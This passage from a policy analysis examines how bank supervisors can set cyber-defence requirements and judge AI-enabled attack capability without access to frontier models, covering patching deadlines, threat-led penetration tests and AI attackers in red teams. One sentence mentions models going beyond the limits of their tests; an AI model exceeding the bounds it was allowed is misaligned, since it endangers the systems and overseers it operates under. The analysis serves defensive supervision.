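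Shared error also weakens evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If three testers report that a model failed, but all used the same poor harness, their reports together provide little more evidence than one of them would.

To avoid double counting, an overseer can list the tests behind the claims instead of the documents that report them. For each claim, it records who ran the model, which version they ran, on which tasks and in what setup. Claims with the same entries count as one test, however many authorities have repeated them. Two claims that share only some entries count for more than one test but less than two independent tests, and the overseer has to judge how likely the shared part is to be wrong.

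### Which sources correct each other

| Source | What it measures | Likeliest error | Event that would expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in tests | What anyone can already do with an open-weight model | Too low for the closed model | The overseer runs the closed model on the same tasks |
| Developer's results | What the model did in a setup the developer chose | Too high for skills it sells, too low near a costly threshold | An outside tester reruns the tasks, or patches reveal the flaws |
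| Outside testers | What the supplied version did on the tester's tasks in the time allowed | Too low for the ceiling, too high for a defended target | The released version does better, or the model fails once defenders respond |
| Lagged access | What an older or restricted version can do | Too low for the newest version | The overseer runs the newest version with its safeguards off |

Three of the four sources tend to underestimate the capability ceiling, so an average of all four would probably be too low. An overseer learns more by combining sources whose errors have different causes.

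Stand-in tests and the developer's results can together give a range for a model's capability. On ExploitBench, the published score for GPT-6 Astra is 100%. An overseer that distrusted this score could reproduce the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for the weaker GLM-5.3, then assume that Astra would score at least that much. The developer's figure is only a possible upper estimate, because an attacker with a better harness might score higher on a test that the model has not already maxed out. Comparing the two sources can also expose an error. If an open model carries out an attack that a developer says its stronger model can't, the developer's test is probably flawed.

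Developers and outside testers are only a partial check on each other. Testers who use their own tasks prevent the developer from choosing only flattering tests, but the developer still supplies the model, so both may have tested a weaker version than customers later receive. Their agreement is more convincing when the tester has confirmed which version it tested and had enough time to investigate failures.

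Whether a test on a stand-in model can correct an outside tester's errors depends on who designed the tasks. UK AISI used its own tasks and cyber ranges for both open and closed models when it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind. Using the same tests makes the comparison fair, but if the ranges are easier to attack than a real bank's network, the results overstate what both kinds of model could do against the bank. An overseer can get a more independent result by running the open model on a network the overseer designed.

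Lagged access is a good check on a developer's account because the overseer can test the older version and compare the results with the published scores. But lagged access and stand-in tests both tend to give estimates that are too low for the newest model, so the overseer should not lower its own estimate because they agree. It should use the higher of the two as its minimum estimate.

### Acting on a range

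After removing duplicates, an overseer will usually still have a range. Suppose it estimates a 30% to 70% chance that a model can breach a well-defended bank, with 50% as its best estimate.

It could act on the worst credible value and plan for 70%. British supervisors do something similar when they ask firms to prepare for "severe but plausible" disruption, and Bailey wrote that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as such. The word "plausible" matters because without it there would always be a worse case to prepare for.

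The best argument against always assuming the worst is that precautions can cause damage too. A bank that expects an attack within hours may install patches without testing them properly. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) identifies patching as a possible source of systemic risk, even in the more benign scenarios. The ESRB gives the example of the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024, which is estimated to have cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. So a supervisor can't find the cautious choice by simply picking the highest estimate of the model's ability.

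The cost is also harder for small firms to bear. The ESRB points out that the fixed costs of software licences, specialist staff and dealings with regulators take a larger share of a small bank's budget. Banks may also stop listening to a supervisor that repeatedly announces the worst case. By June, some people were already calling the spring's fears overstated, and a bank that has spent money on one false alarm may respond slowly to the next warning.

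Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that the two mistakes are not equally bad. A bank can cancel a software licence, but it can't recover stolen data, and one bank's failure can hurt others. The ESRB adds that the weakest link may affect the stability of the whole system, so a small bank's own losses understate the potential harm. Supervisors can also lose credibility by failing to warn. These are good reasons to weigh large losses heavily, but they don't justify treating 70% as certain or ignoring the cost of a precaution.

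A better general rule is to weigh the cost of each mistake. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent losses of *L* should the model be able to breach the bank, it is worth requiring when the probability is above *C*/*L*. Here are three invented examples, in millions of euros:

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented | Worth requiring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning tool at a large bank | 1 | 10 | 10% |
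| Replacing an old core system at a large bank | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| The same scanning tool at a small bank | 1 | 1.5 | 67% |

The large bank should buy the tool anywhere from 30% to 70%, so nobody has to settle how good the model is first. The other two measures are worthwhile only near the top of that range, so an overseer planning for the worst would require both, but one using the best estimate of 50% would require neither. Double counting would also do harm here, because an overseer that had wrongly reached 80% would impose both. If the small bank also handled payments for others, and its failure would cost them a further €2.5 million, the threshold for its tool would fall from 67% to 25%. This supports the ESAs' advice to consider a firm's interconnectedness as well as its size.

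Nobody knows *L* very well, so a supervisor can justify almost any requirement by choosing a large enough loss. The supervisor should publish its assumptions so that banks can challenge them.

Since the evidence changes every few months, the supervisor should also decide in advance what would lead it to change a requirement. It could announce that it will shorten patching deadlines if an open-weight model takes over a hardened network in most of its attempts. One well-run test would be enough for that, because anyone can download the model. For an expensive requirement, such as replacing a core system, the supervisor might wait for results from two tests that use different networks and different harnesses. It should say what would lead it to relax the requirement, such as the newest models repeatedly failing against active defenders even with their safeguards off and a large budget.

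Committing in advance makes it harder for the supervisor to explain away an awkward result and lets banks plan their spending. The ESRB has partly done this by promising to reassess the risk every quarter, but it did not specify in its warning what evidence would change its view.

A trigger can fail if a test becomes too easy or a tester loses access to new models, so each trigger needs a review date. If no new result has arrived by then, the supervisor should keep the requirement and look for another test.

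## Setting requirements that do not depend on one model's score

Some measures, like the scanning tool at the large bank, are worthwhile almost regardless of what a supervisor believes about a model. A supervisor that bases its requirements on such measures can act before anyone has established how capable the newest model is. The ECB mostly took this approach in 2026, but it left out the numbers that would have made its demands easy to check.

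### The ECB's letter of 7 July

In her July letter to chief executives, Buch named no model. She described AI-enabled attacks as a long-term change and not "a risk tied to any single tool", and wrote that they mainly made existing risks faster and larger. Each bank had until 31 October to send its supervisors an action plan with concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable. The plan had to cover six areas:

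- **Exposed systems:** list all software, including suppliers' and open-source components, cut down what outsiders can reach from the internet, and repair the outermost systems first
- **Patching:** find flaws and install patches faster and in larger numbers, with enough staff to do it
- **Monitoring:** watch logs and network traffic for signs of an intruder
- **Management and suppliers:** check that budgets are sufficient and that suppliers can cope with faster disclosure and patching, since the bank remains accountable for work it outsources
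- **Structure:** assume that the outer defences will fail, divide the network so that an intruder can't move freely, and replace outdated systems
- **Recovery:** test backups and rehearse very fast attacks, including ones that use unknown flaws or disable a cloud service

A bank can do all of this without access to a frontier model. Buch suggested AI scanning tools only where appropriate and after the bank had assessed their risks. She also told banks to fix, without delay, the weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections and in a 2024 stress test. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92% of banks, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores.

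The letter went to banks with and without access to Mythos Preview. The ECB supervises about 111 large banks, and *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) notes that these include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. All four parent companies reportedly had access to the model. Those banks could have met a requirement to test systems against it, but most of the others could not.

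Buch told banks to review their risk appetite frameworks, in which a bank's board sets out how much risk it will accept, and to add their own metrics and thresholds, including for more frequent patching. She gave no deadline in days for installing a patch, so one bank could choose three days and another thirty, and both could submit a complete plan. The ECB can't create new legal obligations, but it could have published a deadline as an expectation.

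On 9 November the ECB told the Eurogroup of euro-area finance ministers that it was assessing the plans and would share good practices with the industry (*Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026)). It did not say how many plans were adequate or how fast banks intended to patch.

### What other authorities asked for

Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, acted earlier and was more specific about the threat. On 29 April it emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers, warning that models "such as Anthropic Claude Mythos" greatly shortened the time available to reduce risks. It attached sound practices for responding faster. *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Reuters obtained the email through an access-to-information request, and that some of the recommendations are redacted.

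The ECB also named a specific model at first, but had stopped doing so by July. In May it planned to warn banks about Mythos Preview and similar systems at an urgent meeting, and to encourage American banks with access to share their findings with European banks, according to National Technology News' *ECB presses banks over AI-driven cybersecurity risks*.

On 15 May, the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told firms to plan for the risks from frontier models and reduce them (Muvija M and Abdulla, 2026, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*). The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which British financial firms and authorities work together, issued guidance for firms in June. Buch listed both texts as references for euro area banks, along with government advisories from Singapore, Australia and Canada. American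 regulators had set no formal expectations by 29 May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026).

*Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) is aimed largely at authorities. It describes three imbalances that frontier models make worse: the leading developers are outside the EU, attackers' costs fall while defenders must still follow operational and legal rules, and well-funded firms can adapt more easily than poorly funded ones. To reduce the first imbalance, it calls for the EU and its member states to have timely and proportionate access to new models. It opposes limiting access to certain kinds of institution or certain countries, because this could fragment the EU's financial market.

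The ESRB also listed the authorities' own capability as a weak point. Authorities have to adjust their expectations and stress tests as models develop, so a supervisor that can't follow the models may ask for too little or for the wrong things. However, the ESRB set no target for judging the authorities' progress.

Three weeks after the ECB's letter, the ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) grouped possible measures under prevention, detection and management. Some are more concrete than the ECB's, such as extending automated patching to backup systems, keeping source code confidential, and moving from yearly security tests towards continuous ones. But the ESAs presented these as examples that add no requirements, and expected each firm to choose measures in proportion to its size, connections and risk.

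In a letter of 25 June to Fabio De Masi, a member of the European Parliament, Buch (2026) wrote that euro area authorities did not think the available macroprudential tools, which protect the financial system as a whole, were the best response to cyber risk. This seems right for capital requirements, the best known of these tools. Extra capital helps a bank survive a loss, but it doesn't repair a flaw or restart a payment system.

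### Counting exposure in days

All these authorities worried about time. The ESRB wrote that human experts used to need days or weeks to write a working exploit, and that frontier models can do it in minutes or hours. A supervisor can turn this worry into a simple calculation. Let *P* be the number of days a bank takes to install a patch after its release, and *E* the number of days an attacker needs to build an exploit, counted from the same moment. Then

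exposure = *P* − *E*, or zero if *E* is longer than *P*.

| Attacker's time to an exploit | Exposure if the bank patches in 14 days | Exposure if the bank patches in 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 0 | 0 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 0 |
| 1 day | 13 days | 2 days |
| 1 hour | Almost 14 days | Almost 3 days |

A bank that patches in 14 days has no exposure if attackers need 21 days after a patch comes out to build an exploit. If they need only one day, the bank is exposed for 13 days, though it has changed nothing. A further fall from a day to an hour adds less than one day of exposure. The total can never exceed 14 days as long as nobody has an exploit before the patch comes out.

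This makes time a useful unit for a supervisor that can't run the model. Once exploits take about a day, the supervisor no longer needs to know how much faster the next model is. Cutting the patching time from 14 days to three removes 11 days of exposure in both of the last two rows. A test score can't be used this way, because nobody can say how many days of exposure ten more points on ExploitBench would add.

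A supervisor can also observe these times in real incidents. After an attack, investigators can often establish when the supplier released the patch, when the attacker first used the flaw and when the bank installed the patch. They can do this without knowing which model, if any, the attacker used.

Incident records tend to make attackers look slower than they are. Investigators can date only the first attack that somebody noticed, and there may have been earlier ones. The records also lag behind the models, because criminals need time to get a new model and learn to use it. Stand-in tests can partly correct this. If an open-weight model turns a patch into an exploit in six hours, the supervisor knows that *E* can be six hours or less for that flaw, even if no bank has reported an attack that fast.

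The chance of being hacked still depends on more than days of exposure. Attackers never use many of the flaws they could exploit, and some flaws are in systems they can't reach. A flaw exposed for thirteen days matters far more on a public login page than on a printer in a locked network.

### Flaws without a patch

If an attacker finds a flaw before the supplier does, *E* is negative. Suppose an attacker has an exploit 30 days before the patch comes out. A bank that installs the patch in 14 days is exposed for 44 days, and one that installs it in a day is exposed for 31. The faster bank removes less than a third of the exposure, because patching cannot shorten the 30 days before the patch comes out.

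The rest depends on the software supplier. According to the ESRB, suppliers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public. That custom was reasonable when few people could find such flaws, but it is risky when several models might find the same one within weeks. The same problem arose over a shorter period in the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3, where the exploits were ready before users could get the fixes.

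Buch told banks to put faster changes into their contracts with suppliers. A large bank may be able to negotiate that, but a small one has little influence over a company like Microsoft. European speakers seem to have noticed this problem. In early December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks' Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that outside providers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro area banks.

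Authorities can put some pressure on suppliers, but this works slowly. The ESAs have questioned the critical technology providers they oversee about the new risks, and plan to cover these risks in their 2027 examinations. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and hardware to handle flaws throughout a product's life, but it does not apply in full until December 2027.

Until a patch arrives, a bank has to rely on detecting and containing the intruder, and here too the supervisor can compare two times, the length of an attack and the length of the bank's response. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the "Zero Energy" network took a little over five hours. An attack of that length could succeed against a bank that leaves night-time alarms until the morning, but a bank that isolates a suspicious machine within an hour has a good chance of stopping it, provided the alarm goes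 off early enough. The five-hour figure doesn't predict how long an attack on a real bank would take, but it is a reason for the supervisor to ask how quickly the bank can respond at night.

### Patches that cause outages

Rushed patches can cause outages. The ESRB warned that if too many critical patches arrive at once, firms may have to choose between staying exposed and testing less.

The choice depends on the system. Suppose a breach would cost a bank €50 million and an outage €5 million. A patch would cause an outage 0.1% of the time if the bank tested it for two weeks first, and 1% of the time if the bank installed it within a day. Attackers would have an exploit after one day.

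| | Internet-facing system | Internal system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach per day of exposure | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Expected loss from 13 days of exposure | €650,000 | €6,500 |
| Extra expected loss from outages if the bank patches in a day | €45,000 | €45,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Patch in a day | Test for two weeks |

The bank should rush the patch on its internet-facing system and take longer over the internal one. This supports Buch's instruction to repair exposed systems first, and it is a reason not to set a single deadline for all systems. If the bank finds an intruder in its network, the daily chance in the second column rises sharply, and the internal patch becomes urgent too.

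The number of patches matters as much as how quickly each one is installed. Suppose a bank can test and install 40 patches a week and 50 arrive. After 12 weeks, 120 patches are waiting, and if the bank deals with them in order, a new one waits three weeks before anyone looks at it, even though the bank works as fast as before. If a supervisor simply orders this bank to patch within three days, the bank can't comply and will probably cut tests. It needs more staff, better automation or fewer systems. It can also free up staff by postponing other work, as HSBC did in December with non-mandatory system changes, according to EconoTimes.

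A bank can also reduce the danger of patching quickly. The ESAs recommended automated tests, clear rules on which patches qualify for fast treatment, and a prepared way to undo a faulty patch. A bank can install a patch on a few machines first, watch them for some hours, and then patch the rest. This is particularly important if a supervisor sets the same deadline for every bank, because one faulty patch could otherwise stop many of them on the same day.

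### Requirements tied to a named model

A supervisor could require banks to show that they can withstand a particular model, such as Mythos Preview. Naming the model gets attention. OSFI's email went out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. A technology chief who received it could look up what the model had done and cite the reports when asking the board for money. Even when a supervisor avoids the name, readers may add it. The law firm Linklaters told its clients that the ECB wanted plans for responding to "Mythos-class AI models".

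A requirement that names one model soon goes out of date, though. By the end of the summer, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had moved on to later models. Even in the spring, the name covered more than one version. A bank that had prepared for the named model could have met the requirement in full and still been unprepared for the next one.

Naming a model in a requirement also gives its developer and the developer's government unintended control over the rule. The American export directive in June led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 worldwide. If a bank's duties had applied only while that model was available, they would have lapsed for 18 days, even though the flaws in the bank's software remained. Most banks also couldn't have shown that they met the requirement, because they couldn't run the model. A supervisor should therefore name models in warnings,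 where the name is informative, but not in requirements.

### Requirements triggered by a level of capability

Alternatively, a supervisor could impose stricter duties on banks once any company's model reaches a certain capability level, much as the EU's AI Act does for developers. This would appeal to banks because they would pay for expensive defences only when the threat justified them, and would know the conditions in advance.

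The level has to be measurable. The ESRB defines frontier AI models as those "capable of materially affecting offensive or defensive cyber operations". That definition is adequate for a warning, but it can't serve as a trigger because it includes no test for "materially". Models from 2024 would already qualify on a loose reading. A threshold such as "takes over a hardened network in more than half of its attempts" would be much clearer.

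But somebody then has to run that test on the newest models, and the supervisor can't. A restricted model could pass the threshold months before any result reached the supervisor. The UK institute's loss of early access to some American models shows that this could happen even when a capable tester is available. Tying the trigger to open-weight models solves the measurement problem, but the requirement then takes effect only when attackers already have the capability.

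Banks also need time to respond. Suppose a bank needs 12 months to divide its network into segments, and open-weight models match the best closed models after about six months. If the supervisor acts as soon as a closed model passes the test, the bank will be halfway through when attackers can download an equally good model. To be ready in time, it would have to start six months earlier. At the UK institute's estimated pace, the length of attack that models can carry out grows about 2.4-fold in six months. A supervisor worried about attacks that take a human 20 hours would therefore have to set the trigger at about eight hours. This assumes smooth progress, and a jump like the one in April would use up the six-month margin at once.

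A trigger therefore works better for measures banks can take quickly, such as putting more staff on night duty or shortening an existing patching deadline. For work that takes a year or more, a supervisor that waits for the trigger will usually be late.

### Requirements on outcomes

The ECB's letter comes closest to a third design, in which the supervisor requires results that would protect the bank against any skilled attacker. The bank has to repair exposed systems quickly, contain intruders and restore its services, whether the attacker uses Mythos 5.2, an open model or no AI at all. The requirement still applies when a developer releases a new model, and a supervisor can enforce it without asking a developer for anything.

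Its weakness is vagueness. Almost any bank can claim to be accelerating its patching. A bank that cuts its patching time from 60 days to 45 can say so truthfully, but if attackers need one day, its exposure has fallen only from 59 days to 44. The ESAs' list of examples is even easier to satisfy, because a firm may ignore any item on it. Firms can respond to requirements like these by writing many plans without changing much.

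Differences between banks' systems are a good reason to set different patching deadlines for different systems, but a poor reason to set none. Supervisors can fairly object that if they don't know a bank's systems, they could easily choose a harmful deadline. A three-day rule for everything would have hurt the bank with 40 patches a week. But a supervisor might, for example, expect a bank to install critical patches on internet-facing systems within three days, or else to disconnect or shield the affected system until it can. It might allow two weeks for internal systems.

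The three-day deadline still involves a guess about the attacker's model, but that guess has little influence once exploits take a day or less to develop. Then the right deadline depends mostly on how likely a hurried patch is to cause an outage and what the outage would cost. The bank has records of both, and its supervisor can demand to see them.

A bank's average patching time can hide dangerous delays. Suppose a bank patches 90% of its machines in three days and the other 10% in 60. Its average is 8.7 days. If attackers need 14 days, the bank looks safe by its average, but one machine in ten is open to attack for 46 days. A supervisor should ask how long the slowest machines take to patch. It should also stop banks from meeting the deadline by calling fewer flaws critical. It could, for instance, require them to use the severity rating of the software's maker or a public agency.

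It makes more sense to set patching deadlines by how exposed a system is and how much damage its failure would do to others than by the size of the bank, because an attacker's model can work as quickly against a small bank as a large one. Small banks will object to the cost of meeting the same deadlines, and proportionality is a good reason to spare them paperwork and the more expensive tools. A small bank that can't patch its own public systems in time could pay a provider to run them, although this would make the industry more dependent on a few suppliers, which the ESRB also lists as a danger.

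The ECB may already have the data it needs to choose the numbers. If banks included the thresholds that Buch told them to consider, the ECB has around a hundred patching targets that banks set for themselves. It could publish the range for internet-facing systems without naming any bank, expect all banks to match the pace of the faster ones, and ask the slowest to explain what is delaying them.

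## Judging a firm's defences without the attacking model

A supervisor can check from a bank's records whether it met a patching deadline. It is harder to find out whether the bank would notice and stop a skilled intruder, because someone has to attempt the intrusion, and the people banks hire for this may be less capable than the model the supervisor is worried about.

A supervisor learns much more from such a test when the testers get in than when they don't. If a weaker attacker breaks into a bank, a stronger one could too, so the defences are inadequate. If the weaker attacker fails, the bank may be able to stop both attackers or only the weaker one. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 50% chance that a bank could stop a frontier model. Suppose also that a bank that could stop the model would always stop the human testers, and a bank that couldn't would stop them half the time. The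 chance that the bank could stop the model then falls to zero if the testers get in, but rises only to 67% if they fail.

This reasoning works only if the model could have used the same route as the testers. Testers sometimes enter a building with the bank's consent and plant a device, which a model working over the internet can't do by itself. The supervisor therefore needs to know how the testers got in.

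Human testers still find many weaknesses in firms' defences. *American Banker*'s "UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics" reports that in the British tests analysed in 2025, firms often failed to configure their systems securely and had weak cryptography. A supervisor can tell that a bank with such faults is exposed without using a frontier model.

### Giving the testers a head start

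Testers can make up for being weaker than a real attacker if the bank gives them something the attacker could have got alone. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the EU's common method for threat-led penetration tests, calls this help a leg-up. Leg-ups were meant to compensate for testers having less time than criminals, who can prepare for months, and having to obey the law. The bank should hand over only information that an advanced attacker could have obtained. With AI attackers, a leg-up can also make up for the testers' lack of skill.

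| Concession | What it can represent | What the test then misses |
|---|---|---|
| An account or machine inside the network | A successful phishing message, a dishonest employee or an unknown flaw in a public system | Whether the bank would have blocked or noticed the entry |
| Source code or system designs | Stolen files, months of study, or a model that can analyse programs without their source code | How quickly a model could use them |
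| A known flaw left open, or treated as open | A zero-day that a model has found | How many such flaws a model would find, and where |
| More time | A patient attacker, or many copies of a model working at once | How little time the defenders would have |

The Bank of England already uses the third concession. Under its *CBEST Implementation Guide*, if a firm repairs a flaw that researchers found while preparing the test, the testers can act as if the flaw were still there.

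For a supervisor without the model, the most useful concession to testers is probably a foothold inside the bank's network. The test then has to show only whether the bank would catch an intruder, not whether the model could find a way in, which the supervisor knows least about. In the foreword to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, Andrew Nye of the Bank recommends simulating highly privileged insiders because defences inside a network may be thinner than those at its edge.

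The bank may give the testers help, called a leg-up, and the testers must log each one. The ECB does not allow the bank to switch off security controls or hand over a flag (a target the testers must reach, such as control of a payment system). Capturing four of five flags unaided suggests much weaker defences than capturing four with three leg-ups.

### A test under DORA

The ECB uses TIBER-EU for the tests that DORA requires of large banks. Under its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the authority appoints a test manager to follow the test. A small control team at the bank runs the test and keeps it secret from the bank's ordinary defenders, the blue team.

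The ECB first notifies the bank, which forms its control team and proposes which critical functions to test. The test manager must approve this scope. The bank then hires one outside company to research threats and another to carry out the attack, and the test manager can object to either choice. Large banks are not allowed to use their own staff as attackers.

The research company studies the bank as a criminal would and proposes a range of attack scenarios based on real groups. The head of the control team picks at least three, with advice from the test manager and the attackers. Together, these must cover an interrupted service, corrupted data and stolen data. So the bank largely chooses the scenarios, although the test manager approves the final threat report.

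The attackers, known as the red team, spend two or three weeks planning and then at least 12 weeks attacking live systems. They report to the control team and test manager at least weekly. If the blue team catches them, the control team can propose a way to continue, so a red team that reaches its target may have been caught earlier.

When the attacks end, the control team tells the blue team about the test. The red team has four weeks to write its report, and the blue team must finish its own within ten weeks of the end of the attacks. The two teams then go through the attack step by step. After the test manager assesses both reports, the bank has eight weeks to deliver a summary and a plan for repairs. If the bank uses all the time allowed, the attack and closing phases take about 32 weeks, not counting preparation and research. The length of hacking task that the best models can complete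 would roughly triple in that time, at the pace the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February.

The bank's regular supervisors, who are separate from the test manager, advise on the scope and assess the results and the repair plan at the end. The summary provides good evidence of performance, listing which flags the attackers captured, what the defenders detected, which leg-ups the bank gave and why attacks succeeded.

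The ECB then issues an attestation confirming only that the bank ran the test properly, with no pass or fail grade. A bank whose attackers captured every flag can receive the same attestation as one that stopped them immediately, so a supervisor can't tell from the attestation whether the bank is safe.

### The British version

Britain's scheme, CBEST, has existed since 2014 and gives the regulator more influence over the scenarios. The regulator picks the important services to test, and the firm proposes the systems behind them. An outside research company writes the scenarios. The regulator discusses them at a three-hour workshop and must agree to them before the threat reports become final. It must also agree to any leg-ups. The process takes 9 to 12 months on average, including about 14 weeks for the penetration test phase.

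The regulator receives the attackers' report with names and technical details removed. It also gets their assessment of how well the firm detects and responds to intruders, which the firm can't vet beforehand. At the final review, the attackers say what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. A supervisor worried about AI could also ask them what else an attacker that finds new flaws easily could have achieved. Their answer would only be an opinion, though they would have just been inside the network.

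Under both schemes, the firm chooses and hires its attackers, which badly distorted pollution audits in Gujarat. The Bank of England tries to limit the problem by accrediting the attackers and requiring them to report a firm that manipulates the test, for example by leaving weak systems out of scope or warning its security staff. But an attacker hoping for another contract may hesitate to report a client. The authority could instead assign attackers at random from the accredited list, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors.

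### AI attackers in the tests of 2026

By the summer, British authorities were planning tests with AI attackers. In April, Bacudo wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos AI sparks UK bank cyber stability alarm* (2026) that the Bank of England had begun simulating how tools like Mythos could affect financial stability. But Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) shows that the simulations the Bank planned were of herding, in which trading programs all buy or sell at once. In July, Bailey wrote that the Bank was working to add AI scenarios to its cyber tests, including its stress tests of the whole financial system. According to UK Finance, the Bank was considering such scenarios for CBEST and a companion scheme, STAR-FS, but neither Bailey nor UK Finance named an attacking model.

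Since January 2025, the EU's TIBER-EU framework has allowed one of the three scenarios in a test to be a "scenario-X", which may use methods that experts expect but nobody has yet seen. A test manager could therefore suggest an AI attacker without a change in the law. But scenario-X is optional, and the testers would still need access to a suitable model.

Testers who simulate attacks now use AI tools too. CREST, which accredits testing companies, found that 69% of security providers already used AI in their daily work. It opened an optional accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, and admitted the first companies in September. Accreditation may improve how testers use AI, but it doesn't mean that they use the strongest models. The UK government's study *Commercial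 offensive cyber capabilities* found that commercial red teams copy real attackers only as closely as commercial costs allow. Supervisors should therefore ask for the same details about these tests as they would for any capability test.

The attackers could use an open-weight model on machines the bank controls, so no confidential data would leave the bank. As with any test that uses a stand-in model, a successful attack would show what criminals can already do, but a failed one would not rule out a successful attack by the model it replaces.

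Banks have good reason to worry about running an autonomous attacking model on live payment systems, especially after models went beyond the limits of their tests that summer. If a person approves every action, the attack is safer but slower. The bank could instead run the model on a copy of its network, but it would then learn little about how its staff would respond on a normal working day. A sensible compromise would be to let the model search the copy for the best route and then have human attackers try that route on the live network. Real defenders would then face much of the model's skill, but the attack would still move at human speed.

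### Why the attacker's speed matters

A human red team can make slow defenders look good. In a ten-step attack, for example, the human attackers might complete one step a day and set off an alarm at the fourth. If the bank isolates the affected machine six hours later, it stops them before they finish the fifth step. A model that needed half an hour per step would finish the remaining six steps within three hours of the alarm, so the same response would come too late.

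Supervisors should therefore record how many steps the attackers completed before they set off an alarm, and how long the bank then took to contain them. The containment time depends much less on the attackers' speed, so supervisors can compare it with the pace of a faster attacker. The reports from a TIBER-EU test should contain most of this data, since both teams provide a timeline and the blue team lists what it detected at each step.

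A faster attacker may also trigger more alarms than a patient human would, because it could try many routes at once, and this would help the bank. The UK institute's "Zero Energy" test doesn't show how much this matters, because no defenders were responding. A bank could test this safely by having its red team replay their recorded actions at ten times the speed on a copy of the network, with the night shift on duty.

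### Performance and paperwork

Threat-led tests are thorough but rare, so supervisors also need evidence they can collect more often. Some of this evidence measures what a bank can do, but some shows only what the bank has written down.

| Evidence | What it measures | How a bank could look good without being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Records of time to patch | Performance, if the data come from the machines themselves | Leave forgotten machines off the list, or count a flaw as fixed once someone has scheduled the patch |
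| Detection time in exercises | Performance | Face slow attackers, or warn the security staff |
| Restoration from backup | Performance, if the bank really rebuilds a system | Pick an easy system, a quiet weekend and undamaged backups |
| Sector-wide simulations | Mostly decisions and communication | Describe a recovery that its technicians couldn't carry out |
| Supervisors' stress tests | Performance for banks that restore systems, paperwork for those that only answer questions | Submit well-written documents |
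| Action plans and questionnaires | Paperwork | Promise improvements and rate itself generously |

Patch records are the easiest evidence of performance to obtain. In *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), the data consultant Allison Sagraves recommends measuring how fast organisations fix flaws instead of just counting them. Speed is a better measure, but it can mislead if it covers only flaws rated critical, because models can also combine minor ones in an attack. A bank could fix every critical flaw within three days and still leave such a combination open for months. A supervisor should also pick at random some flaws that the bank says it has repaired and ask it to show that they can no longer be exploited.

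Restoration tests are useful because they assume the attack has succeeded, so the supervisor doesn't need to know what the attacker's model can do. In its 2024 cyber stress test, the ECB told banks to assume an attack had beaten all their preventive measures and damaged the databases of their core systems. All 109 banks answered a questionnaire, but only 28 had to carry out a real recovery test. The results for those 28 are much stronger evidence than the written answers of the rest.

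Even when a bank carries out a real recovery, the result depends on what the supervisor assumes the attacker destroyed. A bank that can restore a database in four hours may need weeks if the attacker has also damaged its backups and staff login system. Bailey wrote that the Bank of England was considering whether critical systems should meet a higher standard. It might expect a "bare metal rebuild" (reinstalling everything on empty machines in an isolated environment) or a stand-in facility that maintains a minimum service. A supervisor could test a rebuild by choosing the systems itself and telling the bank only on the day.

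Sector-wide exercises can reveal problems that no test of a single bank would find. If forty banks plan to call the same specialist company after an attack, each plan may look fine on its own, but most would fail if the banks all called at once. Bailey wants future exercises to focus more on attacks that hit many firms at once or spread through shared suppliers. To measure performance, the organisers would have to make some firms restore systems during the exercise rather than only discuss how they would do it.

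The action plans the ECB collected in October are weaker evidence because they mostly describe what banks intend to do. They will become more useful if supervisors check the promised dates against patch records and restoration tests.

More frequent test attacks would also help. The Dutch central bank's *ART Framework* (2026) describes a lighter scheme, intended partly for institutions that already do full tests but want to test more often. A supervisor could require a short test each year that starts with the attacker already inside the network and measures only how well the firm detects and contains the attack. It would miss a lot, but its results would be more current than those of a full test every three years.

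### When the bank has the model and its supervisor does not

Some banks can test themselves with a model that their supervisor has never used. The ECB was in this position with the European units of American banks that had Mythos Preview. The banks' American supervisors were better placed. Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*, reported in May that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was trying out the model itself. They also reported that banks had formed secretive teams to work with the model, and that many were dealing directly with intelligence agencies.

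In September, the FCA published what firms using frontier models had told it. The firms said the benefits depended less on the model than on the harness, including the tools, the information about their systems and the people checking the results. Without these, a model could produce large numbers of findings that were technically possible but hard to confirm. Even after experts discarded many of them, the rest could overwhelm the teams making repairs. The FCA gave no figures and relied on the firms' own accounts, but these suggest that two banks with the same model may get very different results.

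The number of flaws a bank reports is hard to interpret. If one bank reports 30 and another 300, the first may have better software, or it may have searched only a small part of its software. A bank's report can also be accurate but leave out which systems it didn't search, how much it spent, which findings it dismissed and which flaws it found in suppliers' products.

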